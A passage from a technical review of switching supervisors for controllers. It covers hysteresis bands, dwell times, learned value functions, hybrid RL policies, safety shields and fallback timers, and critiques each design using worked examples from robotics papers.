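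The signals must be positive. If the smallest signal starts at zero, the ratio in the formula is infinite and the bound gives no finite limit. While two signals are both zero, the switching condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which always holds. Designers avoid both problems by adding a small positive constant to each signal.

Scale independence is useful when old errors should count for less than recent ones. If errors fade at a rate λ, the signals can fall, so the argument no longer applies to them directly. Multiplying every signal by e^(λt) makes them nondecreasing without changing any switching decision. If one of the original signals stays bounded, the system switches at most mλ/ln(1 + h) times per second on average over the long run.

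None of this limits the switching in the corridor, because the distance to the wall rises and falls with every cycle instead of accumulating. The logic is better suited to choosing among several models or fallbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* uses a simpler one-way rule to choose among fallbacks. Its supervisor ranks them by worst-case recovery time and, during a recovery, changes only to a faster one. With two fallbacks, it can switch between them at most once per recovery.

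*Safety-Constrained Learning and Control using Scarce Data and Reciprocal Barriers* (Verginis, Djeumou and Topcu, 2021) describes a controller that estimates a machine's unknown dynamics from data and keeps a safety function positive. The controller uses two absolute thresholds on the estimated strength of the command's influence on that function, which can fall to zero. In the paper's example, the safety function limits a two-dimensional velocity (v₁, v₂) to a disc, and the command has no influence on that function along the parabola v₂ = v₁².

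When the command's influence on the current safety function falls to the lower threshold, the algorithm switches to another safety function, which has a smaller safe set but which the command influences enough. It switches back only when the command's influence on the earlier function exceeds the upper threshold. Since both thresholds are fixed positive numbers, the band keeps its width near the parabola, where the width of a ratio band would shrink to zero.

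Verginis and colleagues also require the influence on the new function to start above the lower threshold, so that the algorithm does not have to replace it immediately. However, the stored bits reset to their initial values whenever a new measurement updates the estimate. The band therefore limits switching between updates, but an update inside the band can still cause a switch.

### How safety designs set the band

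Thomas, He and Sentis (2018), in *Safety Control Synthesis with Input Limits*, place both thresholds on a barrier function B, which is −1 at a set of resting states and 0 on the edge of the region from which their fallback can keep the machine safe. Between these values, the fallback lowers B without exceeding motor limits. The supervisor switches to the fallback when B reaches an upper threshold and returns control to the task policy when B falls to a lower one. In their examples, the fallback brings the state exponentially to a resting point, so B always reaches the lower threshold.

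According to Thomas and colleagues, if the lower threshold is close to the upper one, the supervisor holds the machine at the limit by switching rapidly. If it is close to −1, the machine returns to a resting state every time it reaches the limit. The upper threshold can be zero or slightly negative. A negative value reduces the permitted region but allows for noise in the computed value of B.

They write that the gap between the thresholds sets the switching rate only indirectly, because the rate also depends on how fast B changes. In their construction, B near one resting state is r² − 1, where r is the distance from that state as a fraction of the distance to the edge, so a gap in B is not a distance. If the fallback is called at B = 0, a return threshold of −0.1 lies only 5% of the way in from the edge, and one of −0.5 lies 29% in. Near the edge, a 1% error in r changes B by about 0.02.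 By the dwell-time formula, a gap of 0.04 or less would then not guarantee any minimum dwell time.

Their simulation of an inverted pendulum tests the supervisor with almost no band. The motor can deliver 10 newton metres of torque, just enough to hold the pendulum at 1 radian from the vertical. Beyond that angle it falls. The task controller tried to follow reference motions that exceeded the position or speed limit, or would have carried the pendulum just past the point of no return. The supervisor kept the pendulum within all limits, but the torque chattered because both thresholds were close to zero. The simulation therefore supports the safety argument, which depends on the call threshold, but does not show how much a wider gap would reduce the switching. Thomas and colleagues also warn that their model assumes B starts to fall the instant the fallback takes over. If a real machine responds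 more slowly, the thresholds must allow for the delay.

Phan and colleagues switch to the fallback when the task policy's next action would lead to an unrecoverable state. They propose two conditions for switching back, both stricter than requiring that the next action not trigger the fallback. One requires a minimum distance between the current state and the states that would trigger the fallback. Their printed formula uses the largest such distance, but the condition needs the smallest to serve its purpose. The other condition requires that the task policy not trigger the fallback within the next T steps of a simulation. They use it with T = 10 for an artificial pancreas, whose fallback switches off the insulin pump.

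The rover uses the distance condition and measures its clearance to the nearest obstacle. It drives at up to 0.8 m/s and decides every 0.1 s. Under the call condition, it needs enough clearance to brake from its current speed and stop 0.2 m from the obstacle, plus 0.01 m for the blind spots between sensors. At full speed, the total is 0.41 m. The return condition uses this full-speed distance at any speed and adds 0.4 m, the distance the rover can cover in five steps, for a total of 0.81 m.

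The band is therefore 0.4 m wide for a rover at full speed and 0.6 m wide for one at rest, which needs only 0.21 m of clearance. At 0.8 m/s, the rover takes 0.5 s to cross 0.4 m. The supervisor checks one step ahead, which leaves four steps in which it cannot call the fallback again, as Phan and colleagues also state. They do not subtract sensor error. An error of up to 0.05 m would reduce the crossing time to 0.375 s.

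This width is a drawback in tight spaces. The rover is 0.2 m across, so the task policy can drive it at full speed through a straight passage just over 1 m wide without triggering a call to the fallback. If something else triggers a call there, the task policy can't regain control until the rover leaves the passage, because it needs 0.81 m of clearance on both sides, or a total width of about 1.8 m.

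The supervisor called the fallback in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs among obstacles. In those runs the fallback had control for 70,974 steps in total, or about 16 s per run. The random choice of heading probably accounts for some of that time, so the figure does not isolate the time added by the band. Phan and colleagues report that their systems were not very sensitive to the exact distance or T, and conclude that acceptable values are easy to find.

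The 2026 multi-candidate Simplex design expresses its band as a ratio. The state is a robot's sideways distance from a path and its heading error, and a quadratic function V measures the size of this combined error. The fallback provably shrinks the error inside the ellipse V ≤ c. The supervisor returns control to the task policy when V ≤ αc, where α is the *hysteresis ratio*. With α = 0.8, the return threshold is about 11% closer to the center than the edge of the ellipse is. The band's width never shrinks to zero because c is fixed and positive.

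The paper gives two reasons why α may matter little. The more convincing one is that the space between the ellipse and the edge of a much larger region already acts as a hysteresis band, even with α = 1. The supervisor calls the fallback when the predicted state leaves this larger region, from which the fallback can provably bring the robot back to the ellipse. The other reason is that V serves as a common Lyapunov function inside the ellipse, which would make the system stable under arbitrary switching, without dwell times. But a common Lyapunov function must decrease in every mode, and nothing guarantees this for the task policy, so the argument covers switches among suitable fallbacks better than the return of control to the task policy.

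The experiment fits this explanation but can't confirm it. The researchers injected faults into the task policy while the robot followed a circular path in a physics simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise. They compared α = 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, with ten runs for each combination of α, fallback and prediction horizon. At their recommended horizon of ten decisions, the mean deviation from the path during fallback control differed by at most 0.07 m between the three values. For one fallback, the largest deviation was 0.77 m with α = 0.8, 0.67 m with 0.9 and 0.81 m with 1.0, so it showed no consistent trend. The comparison did not count switches, which the ratio is supposed to reduce, and the paper leaves open whether the design needs the ratio.

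One event on the physical robot shows a limit that no choice of α would remove. When the navigation software replanned the path, the estimated curvature jumped, and the supervisor called the fallback for a single decision period of 0.05 s. The return condition held at the next decision, so the robot must already have been within the return threshold, or very close to it, when the call came. The minimum dwell time of a band assumes that both thresholds apply to the same quantity and that this quantity changes at a limited speed, so it is not guaranteed when a jump in another estimate triggers the fallback.

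## Learned policies and value functions as the source of the switching surface

The corridor's supervisor compares a measured position with a threshold that an engineer chose. Many supervisors instead compare a trained network's output with a threshold. The network may be a *safety critic*, which estimates how safe a state is, or a *value function*, which estimates future reward under a given policy. It may also be an ensemble of models whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. The engineer still chooses the threshold, but the network determines which states lie on the switching surface, so nobody knows exactly where it is.

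Suppose a critic estimates the corridor vehicle's distance to the wall, and the supervisor calls the fallback when the estimate falls to 0.1 m. An error in the estimate moves the switching surface by roughly the error divided by the slope of the critic's output. An error of 0.01 moves the surface by 1 cm if the output falls by 1 per metre, but by 10 cm, the whole margin, if the output falls by only 0.1 per metre near the threshold.

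Errors in the estimate may also create extra switching surfaces. Suppose the estimate has a ripple of 1 cm that repeats every 5 cm, making it 1 − x + 0.01 sin(2πx/0.05). It crosses the threshold at about 0.891, 0.900 and 0.909. The task policy acts below 0.891 and between 0.900 and 0.909, and the fallback acts everywhere else. A vehicle that approaches from the left slides along x = 0.891. If a gust pushes it past 0.900, it slides along x = 0.909 instead, almost 2 cm closer to the wall. A test of the critic's average accuracy would show an error of less than 1 cm and would not reveal the extra surfaces.

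### Why an obstacle forces a jump

Some switching surfaces are unavoidable however well the network is trained. Suppose a vehicle must reach a target behind an obstacle, and its policy is *memoryless*, so the command depends only on the current observation. Consider the possible starting points on a loop that runs around the obstacle and through the target. The vehicle goes clockwise from points just to one side of the target and counterclockwise from points just to the other side. These two groups of starting points must meet somewhere farther from the target, and the command switches direction there. A bias toward passing on the left can move the meeting point but cannot remove it.

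A continuous policy fails at this point. If it takes the vehicle clockwise or counterclockwise from one start, it takes it the same way from all starts that are close enough. The clockwise and counterclockwise starts therefore form two disjoint open sets, which cannot together cover a connected stretch of the loop. From at least one start the vehicle goes neither way, so it stops in front of the obstacle or hits it. A policy can avoid this only by jumping from one command to another, which creates a switching surface.

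In Filippov's terms, this surface is escaping, so without noise the vehicle leaves it immediately. But suppose the position reading can be wrong by up to e. When the vehicle is less than e to the left of the surface, an error can put the reading on the right, and the policy then steers right, back towards the surface. If the vehicle crosses, the opposite error can bring it back. Such errors can keep the vehicle in front of the obstacle however small e is, provided the vehicle moves less than e sideways between decisions.

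### Hysteresis-Based RL

De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) show this failure in *Hysteresis-Based RL* with policies trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Their first task is to move a point around a circle to a target at up to 1 radian per second. They trained the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method that adjusts a network's actions directly. The policy learned to take the shorter way round, so the direction it chooses changes at the point opposite the target. With measurement noise of magnitude 0.1, a run that started there was still nearby after 4 seconds, although at full speed it would have reached the target in about 3.1 seconds.

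In the second task, a vehicle drives forward at a constant speed and chooses among five sideways speeds to avoid an obstacle. The policy came from a Deep Q-Network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. With the same magnitude of noise on the sideways position y, the vehicle passed the obstacle from y = 0.15 and y = −0.15 but hit it from y = 0.

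Their remedy, HyRL, adds a memory and a second stage of training:

1. Train an ordinary policy.
2. Find its *critical points*, where a small change in the state sends the system in the opposite direction, and divide the states into two regions that meet there.
3. Simulate each region's motion backwards in time near the critical points, and add the states that this simulation reaches outside the region. The two regions now overlap.
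4. Retrain a separate policy on each enlarged region.
5. Store which policy is active, and change it only when the state leaves that policy's region.

On the circle, half a second of backward simulation extends one region up to an angle of 1.13π and the other down to 0.87π. The overlap of 0.26π, or about 0.82 radians, is a hysteresis band whose width depends on the simulated time.

The paper compares HyRL with the original policies from five starts per task, with each of the two policies initially active and the same noise signal for both methods. HyRL got past the critical points where PPO became stuck and DQN crashed. The paper shows trajectories but no success rates, so the runs demonstrate the mechanism without measuring how often it helps.

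De Priester and colleagues require the overlap to be wider than the noise magnitude, but this condition is also too weak if errors can go in either direction. For the obstacle task, where the noise magnitude is 0.1, they infer from the trajectories that the overlap is at least 0.11 wide. By the earlier dwell-time formula, the width must exceed twice the largest error, or 0.2 in this task.

The paper argues that retraining is no more demanding than the first training, because it starts from the existing policy and neither new network has to represent a jump. A designer should still plan for it as a separate stage, since the paper gives no training times.

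### Several obstacles and alternating errors

*MultiHyRL* (De Priester, Bell and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to vehicles that must pass several obstacles. The policy receives the distance and direction to the target, along with a small overhead image of the area around the vehicle. The researchers trained it with PPO for 5 million steps on a single obstacle. A change of coordinates then adapts the regions to obstacles elsewhere, as long as the vehicle can see only one at a time.

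The search for critical points starts with a grid of states. For each state, the algorithm draws pairs of nearby states on opposite sides of it, simulates the policy from both states in each pair, and adds up the differences between the resulting movements. It keeps the state if the total exceeds a threshold. It then groups the kept states into clusters and repeats the search around them with closer pairs, to filter out large differences that can also occur away from critical points. The search normally requires a simulator that can start from any state, although stored training runs could replace it if they cover the critical areas well enough.

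The researchers build the overlap by labeling positions near the critical points, the target and a center line through the obstacle as belonging to both regions. They train a classifier on these labels to obtain smooth boundaries. During retraining, leaving the assigned region counts as a collision, so one policy learns to pass clockwise and the other counterclockwise. A second stored variable records which obstacle the vehicle is avoiding. The zones around the obstacles also overlap, because otherwise the supervisor could chatter between obstacles instead of between sides.

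The tests used two layouts, with eight and ten obstacles. Decisions were 0.05 s apart, and the observation error changed sign at each one. In the setting with position errors only, one coordinate read 0.2 too high and the other 0.2 too low, so consecutive readings of a stationary vehicle were about 0.57 units apart. The vehicle could move at most 0.05 units between decisions. Other settings had errors in orientation only, or smaller errors in both position and orientation.

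| Errors in the observations | PPO | MultiHyRL |
|---|---|---|
| none | stuck from a few starts | reached the target from all starts |
| position 0.2 | stuck from many starts | reached the target from all starts |
| orientation 0.3 | stuck from many starts | reached the target from all starts |
| position 0.05 and orientation 0.1 | stuck from many starts | reached the target from all starts |

PPO's failures without noise fit the topological argument, because its network is continuous, so its output has to pass through intermediate commands between "left" and "right". Without noise, MultiHyRL usually took slightly longer paths than PPO. In further simulations with moving obstacles, PPO hit some of them and MultiHyRL hit none. The paper gives no percentages or switch counts for any of these tests.

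The comparison is also narrower than the paper's term "adversarial attacks" suggests. The errors follow a fixed alternating pattern regardless of where the vehicle is, and they shift the overhead image without blurring or otherwise corrupting it. The only baseline is a PPO policy trained without such errors. De Priester and colleagues correctly argue that training under attack could not remove the obstruction from a memoryless policy, but it might still reduce the number of starts that fail. A recurrent network, which has memory, would also have been a useful comparison.

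### Surfaces from learned value functions

HyRL and MultiHyRL must locate the critical points before placing an overlap there. De Priester and Sanfelice (2025), in *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching*, consider cases where this is difficult and replace the overlap with a predicted waiting time. They start from a supervisor that compares learned value functions and always selects the policy with the highest value.

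In their simplest example, a point on a line has to reach either −1 or +1. Policy 1 commands the velocity −1 − z at position z, which leads to −1, and policy 2 commands 1 − z, which leads to +1. The learned values are equal at z = 0, as expected, but they also cross near −1.6 and +1.6. Beyond these positions the supervisor selects the policy for the farther target, because that policy moves the point faster and brings it to the nearer target sooner. Nobody designed these two outer surfaces. Both policies move the point in the same direction there, so it crosses them and noise can cause only a brief burst of switching.

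At z = 0, alternating errors of 0.3 kept the point near zero indefinitely. When z is between −0.3 and 0.3, the sign of the error alone determines the reading's sign, so the two policies take turns. Their average velocity is

½(−1 − z) + ½(1 − z) = −z,

which pulls the point towards zero. The errors have turned an escaping surface into an attractive one.

If the errors are instead random, each independent and uniformly distributed between −0.3 and 0.3, the supervisor selects the correct policy more often than the wrong one. The average velocity is then z/0.3 − z, or about 2.3z, which points away from zero. The point may stay near zero for a while but then leaves. Tests with alternating errors therefore show that an unfavorable error pattern can trap the system, but they do not measure how often ordinary sensor noise would do so.

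De Priester and Sanfelice call a state critical when two policies have equal values there and each policy's value rises under that policy and falls under the other. On either side of the surface, the policy that the supervisor selects therefore increases the difference between the two values. This makes the surface an escaping surface in the earlier classification by signs.

A second example has four targets in a plane and a reward that varies periodically with position, which makes the boundaries between the policies' regions irregular. The supervisor that always selected the policy with the highest value chattered from at least one starting point, even without noise.

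The surface between a task policy and a fallback is usually a sliding surface, as in the corridor. A wide enough hysteresis band lets the system leave an escaping surface permanently, but it only slows the oscillation on a sliding surface. This limits what the HyRL results imply for safety supervisors.

Learned policies can produce this kind of oscillation without any sensing error. In an example from *SAC-MoE* (2025), a simple car model has two modes with different dynamics, and a separate policy was trained for each. A supervisor was given the correct mode and selected between the policies, but the car became trapped at the boundaries between modes, where the policies pursued conflicting courses. The combination earned less reward than the first policy did alone.

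### A reported 96% reduction in switching

Li reports in *RSCA* that hysteresis reduced "mode chatter" by 96% in a supervisor that switches between a fast learned policy and a slower planner that simulates possible actions. The planner has the same goal as the policy but uses more computation, and it has no safety guarantee, so it isn't a fallback in the sense used here. The experiments use simulated control tasks, including CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) and Hopper (a one-legged robot). The abstract gives 10 runs with different random seeds, but the results table lists only 5 for Hopper.

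The supervisor measures uncertainty U as the disagreement among several learned models of the system. It then updates a number α between 0 and 1 at every step:

α_t = β·α_(t−1) + (1 − β)·σ(k(U_t − τ)),

where τ is a threshold, k sets how sharp the transition is, and σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. The planner's mode is the one with α ≥ 0.5. With β = 0 the supervisor has no memory, while β = 0.9 gives most of the weight to the previous value.

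The 96% figure comes from one test, which added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the observations used to estimate uncertainty. The controllers received the true state, so the test isolates the effect of noise on the switching decision. The memoryless version switched modes an average of 25.1 times per episode, and the version with β = 0.9 switched 1.0 times. The memoryless count had a standard deviation of 101.2 at low gravity, so a few episodes may account for most of the switches.

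The mechanism that Li calls hysteresis is a smoothing filter with a single threshold. If the uncertainty jumps from very low to very high, α follows 1 − 0.9^t and takes seven steps to exceed 0.5, which agrees with the delay of 5 to 10 steps that Li reports. The filter delays every switch, whereas a hysteresis band can switch to the fallback immediately and delay only the return. The filter also doesn't guarantee a minimum dwell time, because the smoothed signal can still hover around 0.5.

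The delay was harmful in a separate test without noise, where 20% of CartPole episodes at the highest gravity failed with β = 0.9 and none failed with β = 0. Li attributes the failures to hesitation and intermittent switching near the threshold. Elsewhere, however, Li puts the additional failure rate at extreme gravity at about 3%. The results for the memory effect, which Li measures as the area between the switching curves for rising and falling gravity, are also inconsistent. The area is 0.65 in the main CartPole experiment but almost zero in a later test with the same β and a full store of past data.

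The switch count may also understate how often the active controller changes, because it appears to record threshold crossings. In the published algorithm, α is a probability, and the supervisor draws the controller at random at each step. If α stays at 0.5, the controller changes every second step on average without α crossing the threshold. For a safety supervisor, the 96% is therefore evidence that smoothing a noisy uncertainty signal steadies the mode, but it is weak evidence about wear or safety.

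*Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) isolates the effect of hysteresis more cleanly. It keeps one trained table of action values and changes only the rules applied at run time. Without hysteresis, the robot reversed its heading more often and its turning commands varied more. The robot could already reach its goal using the table, so hysteresis mainly made its motion smoother. However, the test covers switching between the actions of one policy and involves no fallback.

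### Training with a shield in the loop

A shield that acts during training changes the data from which the policy learns. In the corridor with a decision every 0.01 s, the fallback controls one step in three. If the training algorithm pairs the task policy's proposed command with the resulting motion, then in those steps driving towards the wall at 1 m/s appears to move the vehicle away from it at 2 m/s. If the algorithm records the executed command instead, the data describe the motion correctly but include actions that the policy did not choose, which violates an assumption of methods such as PPO.

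With hysteresis, the outcome of a proposed command inside the band also depends on the stored mode. If the policy does not receive the mode as an input, the outcome can't be predicted from its inputs and appears random. Designers who train with a latched shield should therefore include the stored mode in the policy's observations.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids part of this problem by updating the policy on simulated runs in which the shield does not act. A simulated run ends at the first unsafe state, and the policy receives no reward after that. Real runs, with the shield in place, supply data for the simulation model and the starting states for simulated runs.

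The model consists of Gaussian processes, which give an uncertainty with every prediction. At each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the task policy acted once and the fallback then took over. It lets the task policy act only if the predicted states, with an allowance for uncertainty, stay safe and end in a region where the fallback can keep the system indefinitely. The shield is unlatched and its check starts from a noisy observation, so near the switching surface, small errors can reverse its decision. The surface also moves during training, because new data change the predictions and their uncertainty.

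In their experiments, the shield prevented all safety violations once the model was well calibrated, although some occurred early in training. At the end of training, the learned policy was still unsafe without the shield. Training with a shield therefore does not necessarily produce a policy that stays away from the switching surface, and the supervisor may have to keep intervening after training.

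In the Hopper task, the shield intervened at every step, so the task policy never had control and no switching occurred. The robot earned exactly 1000 points in 1000 steps, the maximum for staying upright. The corridor's supervisor intervenes less but switches constantly. Goodall and Belardinelli also record how often the shield overrides the policy, but this rate does not distinguish one long intervention from many short ones. Their main results do not isolate the effect of switching on learning. Li's figures are the only switch counts in the experiments described here, and they do not come from a safety shield.

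A supervisor can also prevent a policy from learning by withholding control. Li tested a version that measured uncertainty by the randomness of the fast policy's actions. An untrained policy acts almost at random, so the supervisor selected the planner. The fast policy then gained little experience and remained random, and the system stayed in planner mode for 99.5% of episodes. Goodall and Belardinelli instead attribute the constant intervention in Hopper to the limits of the fallback and the small region in which they could verify it. More training of the task policy would not enlarge that region.

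## Waiting times and predictive timers

A minimum dwell time makes the supervisor wait between switches however the state moves, whereas a hysteresis band requires the state to travel some distance before the next switch. The supervisor resets a clock at every switch and ignores its switching conditions until the clock reaches T. *On the robustness of hybrid control systems to measurement noise* (2017) adds such a clock to a controller solely to keep consecutive jumps at least a minimum time apart.

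At most t/T + 1 switches can then occur in t seconds, as with a fixed decision period, so no execution can be Zeno. This bound holds for all controllers and all sensor errors, whereas a hysteresis band no longer guarantees a minimum dwell time once the errors exceed half the band's width.

Dwell times can also prevent the instability caused by switching between stable controllers. In the example with controllers A and B, alternating at every step doubled the size of the state each time. If each controller must act for at least two steps, the state is (0, 0) after the first two. In the two-matrix example, a dwell time of 2.2 time units is enough. By then the temporary growth under either matrix has ended, and the state is closer to the origin than when that controller took over.

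*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) applies a minimum dwell time to an algorithm that learns which of several controllers performs best. A filter keeps each controller active for at least τ time steps, with τ calculated from constants that describe the controllers' stability. The state then stays bounded whatever sequence of controllers the learning algorithm proposes. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) recalculates the minimum dwell time before each switch. Its algorithm uses a learned controller if there is enough data to certify it, and a known stabilizing fallback otherwise. The dwell time depends on which kind of controller acts before and after the switch. Both methods rely on stability properties that an uncertified task policy doesn't have.

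### Holding only the fallback

A waiting time can make a safe supervisor unsafe if it delays the call to the fallback. Suppose the corridor's supervisor returns control to the task policy at x = 0.85 and must then wait 0.2 s. The vehicle passes the call threshold of 0.9 after 0.05 s, but the supervisor can't respond for another 0.15 s. By then the vehicle would be at x = 1.05, so it hits the wall at x = 1.

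To be safe, the task policy therefore needs a maximum running time rather than a minimum one. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter called gatekeeper that calculates the longest time the task policy can certifiably continue before the fallback takes over. In the corridor, this time is at most 0.15 s from x = 0.85.

The remedy is to impose a minimum holding time only on the fallback. The supervisor switches to the fallback without delay at x = 0.9 and keeps it active for at least 0.1 s, which takes the vehicle to x = 0.7. The task policy then needs 0.2 s to return to x = 0.9. The vehicle advances 0.2 m in each 0.3 s cycle, so its forward speed is still 2/3 m/s. A hysteresis band with a return threshold of 0.7 gives the same figures.

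This one-sided rule also prevents Zeno behavior. Consecutive calls to the fallback are at least T seconds apart, so in t seconds the supervisor makes at most t/T + 1 calls and roughly twice as many switches. The task policy has no minimum dwell time, because the supervisor may have to call the fallback again immediately.

The supervisor must check the state as well as the clock before returning control. Suppose a gust pushes the vehicle to x = 0.98 and the wind slows the fallback to 0.5 m/s. After 0.1 s the vehicle is at 0.93, still beyond the call threshold.

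### The behavior-tree rule

*Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (Sprague and Ögren, 2018) describes a behavior tree that swings up a pendulum on a moving cart and uses different conditions for entering and leaving its safety fallback. An emergency controller takes over as soon as the cart is too far from the center and keeps control until the cart is almost at rest near the center. A neural network normally does the task, but if it takes longer than a set time, a slower model-based controller with a convergence guarantee replaces it.

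The theorem uses two nested regions. Once the state leaves the outer region, the emergency controller must bring it back to the inner one. The model-based controller must be able to reach the goal from every state in the inner region. The outer region must contain every state from which the model-based controller can reach the goal, so that the emergency controller does not interrupt it on the way.

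*An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* adds a waiting time to this design. The basic tree runs the data-driven controller while the condition "Risk OK" holds and otherwise runs the fallback, Reduce Risk. To prevent chattering, the modified tree runs the data-driven controller only if the risk has been acceptable for the last T seconds. A single unacceptable state makes this condition false, so Reduce Risk still takes over immediately.

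The behavior-tree rule starts the clock when the risk becomes acceptable, not when the fallback takes over. If a gust pushes the corridor vehicle to x = 0.96, a 0.1 s clock that starts when the fallback takes over runs out when the vehicle is at x = 0.76. Under the behavior-tree rule, the fallback takes 0.03 s to bring the vehicle back to the line and then runs for another 0.1 s, which brings it to x = 0.7. With this rule, the vehicle therefore ends up equally far from the line after a large gust and a small one.

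The paper proves that the waiting time does not prevent the tree from reaching its goal. The proof has three steps:

1. The original tree, with only the model-based controller, converges. The new tree also converges if it adds no transitions to other parts of the tree and leaves the data-driven controller and Reduce Risk for good after a finite time.
2. A condition called "Time OK" ensures this. It fails permanently after a set time, and the model-based controller then takes over.
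3. The waiting time only transfers some states from the data-driven controller to Reduce Risk. The set of states in which one or the other acts stays the same, so the first two steps still apply.

Convergence therefore comes from the time limit, and the lemma would hold even if the two controllers switched rapidly until then. The lemma also doesn't show how much a given T reduces switching. An earlier lemma, which gives conditions for the second step, requires Reduce Risk to report success only in states that satisfy "Risk OK". With the modified condition, Reduce Risk must not report success before the T seconds are over, or the tree would treat the whole task as finished.

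The paper suggests a counter that rises by Δt/T in each time step Δt with acceptable risk, so it reaches 1 after T seconds. As printed, the counter returns to zero one step after reaching 1. With T = 1 s and steps of 0.05 s, the data-driven controller would act in only one step out of 21. The counter should stay at 1 while the risk remains acceptable.

### A wait of 12.45 seconds

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* calculates the waiting time from the fallback's recovery time. The task policy is a neural network that steers a delivery robot, and the fallback is a simple path-following controller limited to 0.5 m/s. The robot must stay within 1 m of its path. The supervisor switches to the fallback as soon as the robot's state leaves a precomputed safe region. It returns control to the neural network only when the state is back in that region and at least 12.45 s have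 passed since the switch.

The researchers found this time by simulating the fallback from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths, or about 1.2 million runs. They counted the robot as recovered once it had stayed within 0.1 m of the path for 1.5 s. The slowest recovery from within the safe region took 12.45 s.

They then tested the supervisor with a deliberately undertrained task policy, in 30 simulated runs on each of two tracks. The results for the track with square corners show both the benefit and the cost:

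| Controller | Largest distance from the path (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrained task policy alone | 2.75 | 0.81 |
| Fallback alone | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Both, with the supervisor | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The supervisor kept the robot within the limit, but the robot was barely faster than with the fallback alone. The fallback drives about 6 m in 12.45 s, and the straight sections of this track are 7.5 or 10 m long. When the supervisor calls the fallback at a corner, the fallback therefore drives most of the next straight section, where the task policy could have gone faster. On a gently curved track, the fully trained policy averaged 0.54 m/s with or without the supervisor, which suggests that the supervisor rarely or never intervened there.

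The largest distance, 0.94 m, also exceeds the 0.68 m that the earlier simulations predicted for the safe region. The researchers explain that those simulations did not cover such sharp corners. The waiting time comes from the same simulations, so recovery at a corner might take longer than 12.45 s.

A switching rule can require a minimum average dwell time instead of a minimum for every dwell, which allows some short dwells if the average is long enough. This could give the task policy more time in control but would require closer monitoring. Neither requirement guarantees that the combined system is stable, because dwell-time theory assumes stable controllers and the task policy isn't guaranteed to be stable. The safety of this design depends on the condition that calls the fallback and on the fallback itself.

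### A timer that predicts how long to wait

The timer-based supervisor of de Priester and Sanfelice calculates a new waiting time at every switch. It chooses among several goal-seeking policies, none of which is a safety fallback. *Robust Supervisory Control for Uniting Two Output-Feedback Hybrid Controllers with Different Objectives* (2013) describes an earlier supervisor with a stored mode and a timer, but its timer has a fixed threshold.

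The state of the new system has four parts:

| Part of the state | Between switches | At a switch |
|---|---|---|
| z, the physical state | follows the dynamics ż = f(z, π_q(z)) under the active policy π_q | stays the same |
| τ, the clock | rises by 1 per second | returns to 0 |
| q, the number of the active policy | stays the same | changes to a policy with the highest value at z |
| δ, the waiting time | stays the same | takes a newly predicted value |

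Each policy q has a learned value function V_q. The active policy stays in control while τ ≤ δ or while it has the highest value. The supervisor switches when τ ≥ δ and another policy has a higher value.

To predict the waiting time, the supervisor uses a model of the system to simulate the newly chosen policy q from the present state, up to a maximum time δ_max. Let χ(η) be the predicted state after η seconds. For each η, the supervisor calculates how much better the best other policy p would be at that state, relative to the size of the current policy's value:

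[max V_p(χ(η)) − V_q(χ(η))] / (|V_q(χ(η))| + ϵ).

The waiting time δ is the first η at which this ratio reaches a threshold μ. If the ratio doesn't reach μ within δ_max, the waiting time is δ_max. The small positive constant ϵ prevents division by zero.

The absolute value in the denominator matters because predicted values can be negative. Suppose the active policy has a predicted value of −0.40 and another has −0.45. Dividing the difference, −0.05, by −0.40 would give +0.125, so with μ = 0.1 the worse policy would count as an improvement. Dividing by the absolute value gives −0.125 instead.

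The earlier example, with targets at −1 (policy 1) and +1 (policy 2), shows how the waiting time adapts. If δ_max = 0.5 s and the supervisor chooses policy 2, with velocity 1 − z, at z = 0.05, the model predicts that the point will be at 0.42 after 0.5 s. Policy 2 has the higher value along the whole path, so the supervisor waits the full 0.5 s.

At z = −2, the supervisor also chooses policy 2, although policy 1's target is closer. The predicted point passes −1.6, where the two values are equal, after 0.14 s and reaches policy 1's target at −1 after 0.41 s. Policy 1 becomes 10% better somewhere between these positions, so the waiting time ends before the point reaches the target. With a fixed wait of 0.5 s, the point would pass the target and reach −0.82.

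#### Choosing the threshold and the maximum

The threshold μ affects only the prediction. Once the waiting time ends, any policy with a higher value can take over, even if its advantage is smaller than μ. A small μ allows short waiting times when the values are almost equal, while a very large μ makes every waiting time equal to δ_max, so the supervisor becomes a fixed timer. De Priester and Sanfelice recommend that μ exceed the largest relative change in value that sensor noise can cause. They estimate this change as the noise magnitude times the steepest slope of the value functions, divided by a typical value.

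The maximum δ_max must be long enough for the system to move away from a critical state by more than the noise. A longer maximum requires more computation and, combined with a large μ, can keep a poor policy active for longer. The paper's formula sets the lower limit for δ_max at the noise magnitude divided by the system's greatest speed. This is the shortest time in which the system could move that far, but a reliable limit would have to use its lowest speed near the critical state. For positions between −3 and 3 in the line example, the greatest speed is 4, so the formula allows any δ_max above 0.075 s for noise of 0.3. The experiment used 0.5 s.

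#### Non-Zeno behavior and robustness

The paper's Proposition 2 assumes that the value functions are continuous and that the policies and dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, which limits how fast they can change with the state. Under these assumptions, a solution exists from every permitted starting state, continues indefinitely and is never Zeno. If the solution stays bounded, the times between its switches also have a positive lower bound.

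The supervisor switches to a policy with the highest value, so the ratio is zero or negative immediately after the switch. Because the ratio changes continuously, it needs some time to reach the positive threshold μ.

Theorem 1 also assumes that each policy brings the system from every state to its own bounded target set, and that the policy's value function is highest on that set and strictly decreases with distance from it. The theorem then states that the supervisor preserves convergence to the targets and prevents chattering if measurement noise is sufficiently small. It does not give a bound on the noise.

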